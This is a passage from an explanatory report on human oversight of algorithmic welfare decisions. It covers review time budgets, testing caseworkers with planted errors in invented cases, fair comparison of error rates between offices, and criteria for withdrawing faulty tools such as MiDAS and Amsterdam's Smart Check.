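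If the office cannot hire anyone, it could fully review the 300 harder cases, which take 13,000 minutes, and use the remaining 1,400 minutes to review 175 of the routine ones. Decisions in the other 425 would take effect without review. The office should openly treat these as automated decisions and accept any legal consequences, instead of asking caseworkers to sign them. The plan would fail if one caseworker were ill for a month, because the available time would fall to 12,000 minutes, which is too little even for the harder cases.

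The office should choose the 175 at random, because software that gets a case wrong may also label it as routine. If 2 per cent of routine recommendations are wrong, the month's 600 contain 12 errors, and the sample will include three or four of them. The EDPS warns that sampling often finds errors only after a decision has taken effect and gives no protection to people outside the sample. Holding back the sampled decisions until someone has checked them solves only the first problem. Over a year, however, the sample would contain about 42 errors, probably enough to reveal a common cause.

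The business case for the software should also include staff time for review. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban expect the cost of oversight to offset the efficiency gains agencies hope for.

### Testing offices with planted errors

Caseworkers who have enough time may still miss errors, and an agency cannot tell from override rates whether they do. It can test this directly by giving them closed or invented cases in which it already knows that some recommendations are wrong.

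Airports use a similar method called Threat Image Projection. As the EDPS describes it, the system inserts pictures of fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable times and immediately shows the screener whether she found or missed them. This is meant to keep screeners alert when real threats are rare. In a welfare office, a test file might contain a payslip for €1,100 where the system has recorded €1,700, or a letter showing that a client missed an appointment because she was in hospital.

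The number of test cases determines what the agency can learn. Suppose it wants to distinguish an office that detects 60 per cent of wrong recommendations from one that detects 40 per cent. It wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a difference of this size (80 per cent power), and accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when the offices are really equal (5 per cent significance, two-sided). The standard formula for comparing two shares gives the number of wrong recommendations needed in each office:

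*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power, and 0.5 is the average of the two detection rates. Smaller differences need far more cases. Distinguishing a detection rate of 55 per cent from one of 45 per cent would take about 392 cases per office, so a small office cannot expect a precise ranking from a test like this.

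The test also needs correct recommendations, or a caseworker could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. With 97 correct and 97 wrong recommendations at 20 minutes a case, each caseworker in an office of six would spend about 11 hours on the test, or 25 minutes a week over half a year. Spreading the cases out also makes staff less likely to be on their best behaviour throughout. Even so, half the test recommendations would be wrong, compared with perhaps one in ten or one in fifty in real work. Staff who notice this may look harder than usual, so the test probably overstates how well the office catches errors in real work.

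Wrong overrides can outweigh the corrections, as they did in the invented Millbrook office. Suppose the tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and caseworkers correct 60 per cent of those errors. Review reduces the total number of errors only if caseworkers wrongly override fewer than one in 15 correct recommendations, or about 6.7 per cent. If they wrongly override 4 of the 97 correct test cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 10 per cent, so the test can't show whether review reduces errors. Having an independent expert check the office's real overrides, which are usually few, would cost less than adding hundreds of test cases.

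Ninety-seven cases are enough to compare the current staff of two offices, provided that each office divides the cases evenly among its staff. A difference between the offices would not show that management or caseload caused it, because one office may have hired two unusually careful people. To attribute the difference to how offices are organised, an agency would have to test many offices, or change something in a random half of them and test again.

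Somebody also has to decide the right answers, which is fairly easy for a payslip but much harder for a report of neglect. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022) describes social decisions as ones that depend on inferences about other people's intentions, behaviour and beliefs, and experts can reasonably disagree about those. The agency could have two experts judge each case separately and drop any they disagree on, but it would then learn little about the most contentious work. In closed cases, the known errors are mostly ones that clients appealed, so the agency would have to invent examples of other kinds.

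Caseworkers cannot telephone an invented client, so a test that uses invented cases removes one of their main advantages over the software. A colleague could play the client, or the file could include a note that the caseworker sees only if she asks for more information. Otherwise the test will measure how closely caseworkers read files but not whether they know when to call.

Agencies must never plant errors in the cases of live claimants. With 97 planted errors, an office that detects 60 per cent would miss 39, and one that detects 40 per cent would miss 58. Each missed error could leave a claimant without rent money or facing an investigation. Correcting the decision afterwards would not undo an eviction, and even an error that the caseworker catches could delay a payment. Test cases in the ordinary work queue therefore need a technical block that prevents them from producing a payment,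 a letter or an entry in a real person's file.

The agency can still study live cases by looking for existing errors. The EDPS describes the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks a decision. A second caseworker who sees the first one's answer may just agree with it, so when the agency is measuring errors, it is better for both to decide independently. The agency can then look for errors where they disagree, but comparing their answers cannot reveal a mistake that both make.

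Staff should know that the agency runs such tests, and managers should use the results to improve working conditions and training. The EDPS cites research in which experiencing a system's failures during training reduced automation bias, so promptly telling staff which errors they missed could itself be useful. If managers used the scores to discipline individuals, caseworkers might start overriding anything that looked like a test.

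### Comparing offices whose clients differ

Giving every office the same test cases removes differences between clients. When an agency uses real decisions instead, it has to compare similar cases. Suppose independent experts check 1,000 decisions in each of two invented offices, Hillside and Portside.

| | Hillside | Portside |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 900, of which 18 wrong (2%) | 500, of which 5 wrong (1%) |
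| Complex cases | 100, of which 20 wrong (20%) | 500, of which 75 wrong (15%) |
| **All cases** | **38 wrong (3.8%)** | **80 wrong (8%)** |
| **Adjusted to the same mix** | **7.4%** | **5.2%** |

Portside does better than Hillside with both simple and complex cases, but its overall error rate is twice as high because a larger share of its cases are complex. The last row adjusts for this by applying the two offices' combined mix, 70 per cent simple and 30 per cent complex, to each office. Hillside's adjusted rate is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4 per cent.

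The adjustment works only if the offices define a complex case the same way. If caseworkers choose the label, an office can improve its adjusted rate by calling more cases complex. It is safer to sort cases by facts recorded before the caseworker enters anything, such as the number of employers in the tax records. This sorting will still miss differences that nobody recorded. As a check, offices could exchange a random sample of closed files, without the original decisions, and see whether they would decide each other's cases the same way.

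Chance also affects the error rates measured in small offices. If experts find 10 errors in 200 decisions, the office's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 9 per cent. If an agency publishes a league table of such figures, the rankings will mostly reflect chance.

Some differences should remain after a fair comparison. Higher rents justify higher support, and a Belgian municipality may lawfully decide how much additional help to give. A difference that depends on which caseworker a client meets is harder to defend. An agency can test a difference by asking whether the office could publish its reason in advance and apply it to everyone in the same position. Office A could publish its ceiling of €150, and residents could hold the council responsible for it, but the office could hardly publish a rule that some caseworkers enter last month's wage and others an average.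 A published rule may still be unfair or too mean, but people can argue about it.

Uniform decisions may not be neutral, because, as Kersing argues, claims of objectivity hide political choices in the design of data-driven tools. An office that departs from a tool may therefore be rejecting a political choice as much as making an error. But caseworkers may also quietly replace public policy with their own. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev, Schmude and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard machine learning dataset to show that a reviewer can greatly affect overall results even if she is allowed to change only a limited number of recommendations. Managers should therefore specify which departures are corrections, which are permitted local choices, and who may make them.

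### When to change or withdraw the tool

Better review is the wrong remedy when the tool itself is faulty, as Robodebt was. Michigan's fraud detection system, MiDAS, was also faulty. In an article on welfare fraud algorithms, Gilman reports that it used incomplete data, made inaccurate calculations and did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes. Its notices were designed to make people admit to fraud inadvertently. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban put the state's liability from the resulting lawsuits at $75 million.

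Review also comes too late if being selected for it is itself the harm. Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a tool that scored welfare applications for possible fraud and sent the high-risk ones to staff for further scrutiny. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, it disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, and the city suspended it after criticism. Even if staff had cleared every innocent applicant, these groups would still have faced more questions than everyone else. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that age, gender and language could raise a person's score in Rotterdam's system, and a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot correct that.

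For tools without such obvious faults, an agency can compare the error rate after review with the rate caseworkers would have without the tool. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and caseworkers correct 60 per cent of its errors but wrongly override 4 per cent of its correct recommendations. In 1,000 cases, 40 of the tool's errors remain and caseworkers add 36 new ones, so 7.6 per cent of decisions are wrong. If caseworkers would get only 6 per cent wrong without the tool, the agency should withdraw it or restrict it to cases where it helps. The comparison should give extra weight to errors that do serious harm, and include any time the tool saves that staff could spend on clients.

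Before introducing a tool, the agency should decide which results would lead it to change or withdraw the tool, and who has the power to do so. It also needs a fallback. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that staff be able to return quickly to a process without AI, and suggest presuming in the applicant's favour if a lack of oversight delays decisions. Both measures could be expensive, and both depend on caseworkers who can still assess a case themselves. Staff could keep that skill by deciding a few cases a week without the software, which would also show how often they make mistakes unaided.

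When many municipalities use the same tool, the others need to know if one finds a fault. AUTO-WELF proposes a national algorithm ombudsman who would collect such experience, and a European public register that would include simple rule-based systems outside the AI Act. Until such bodies exist, a municipality that finds a fault could notify the supplier and the other municipalities, so that they can search their own closed cases for people who are owed money.
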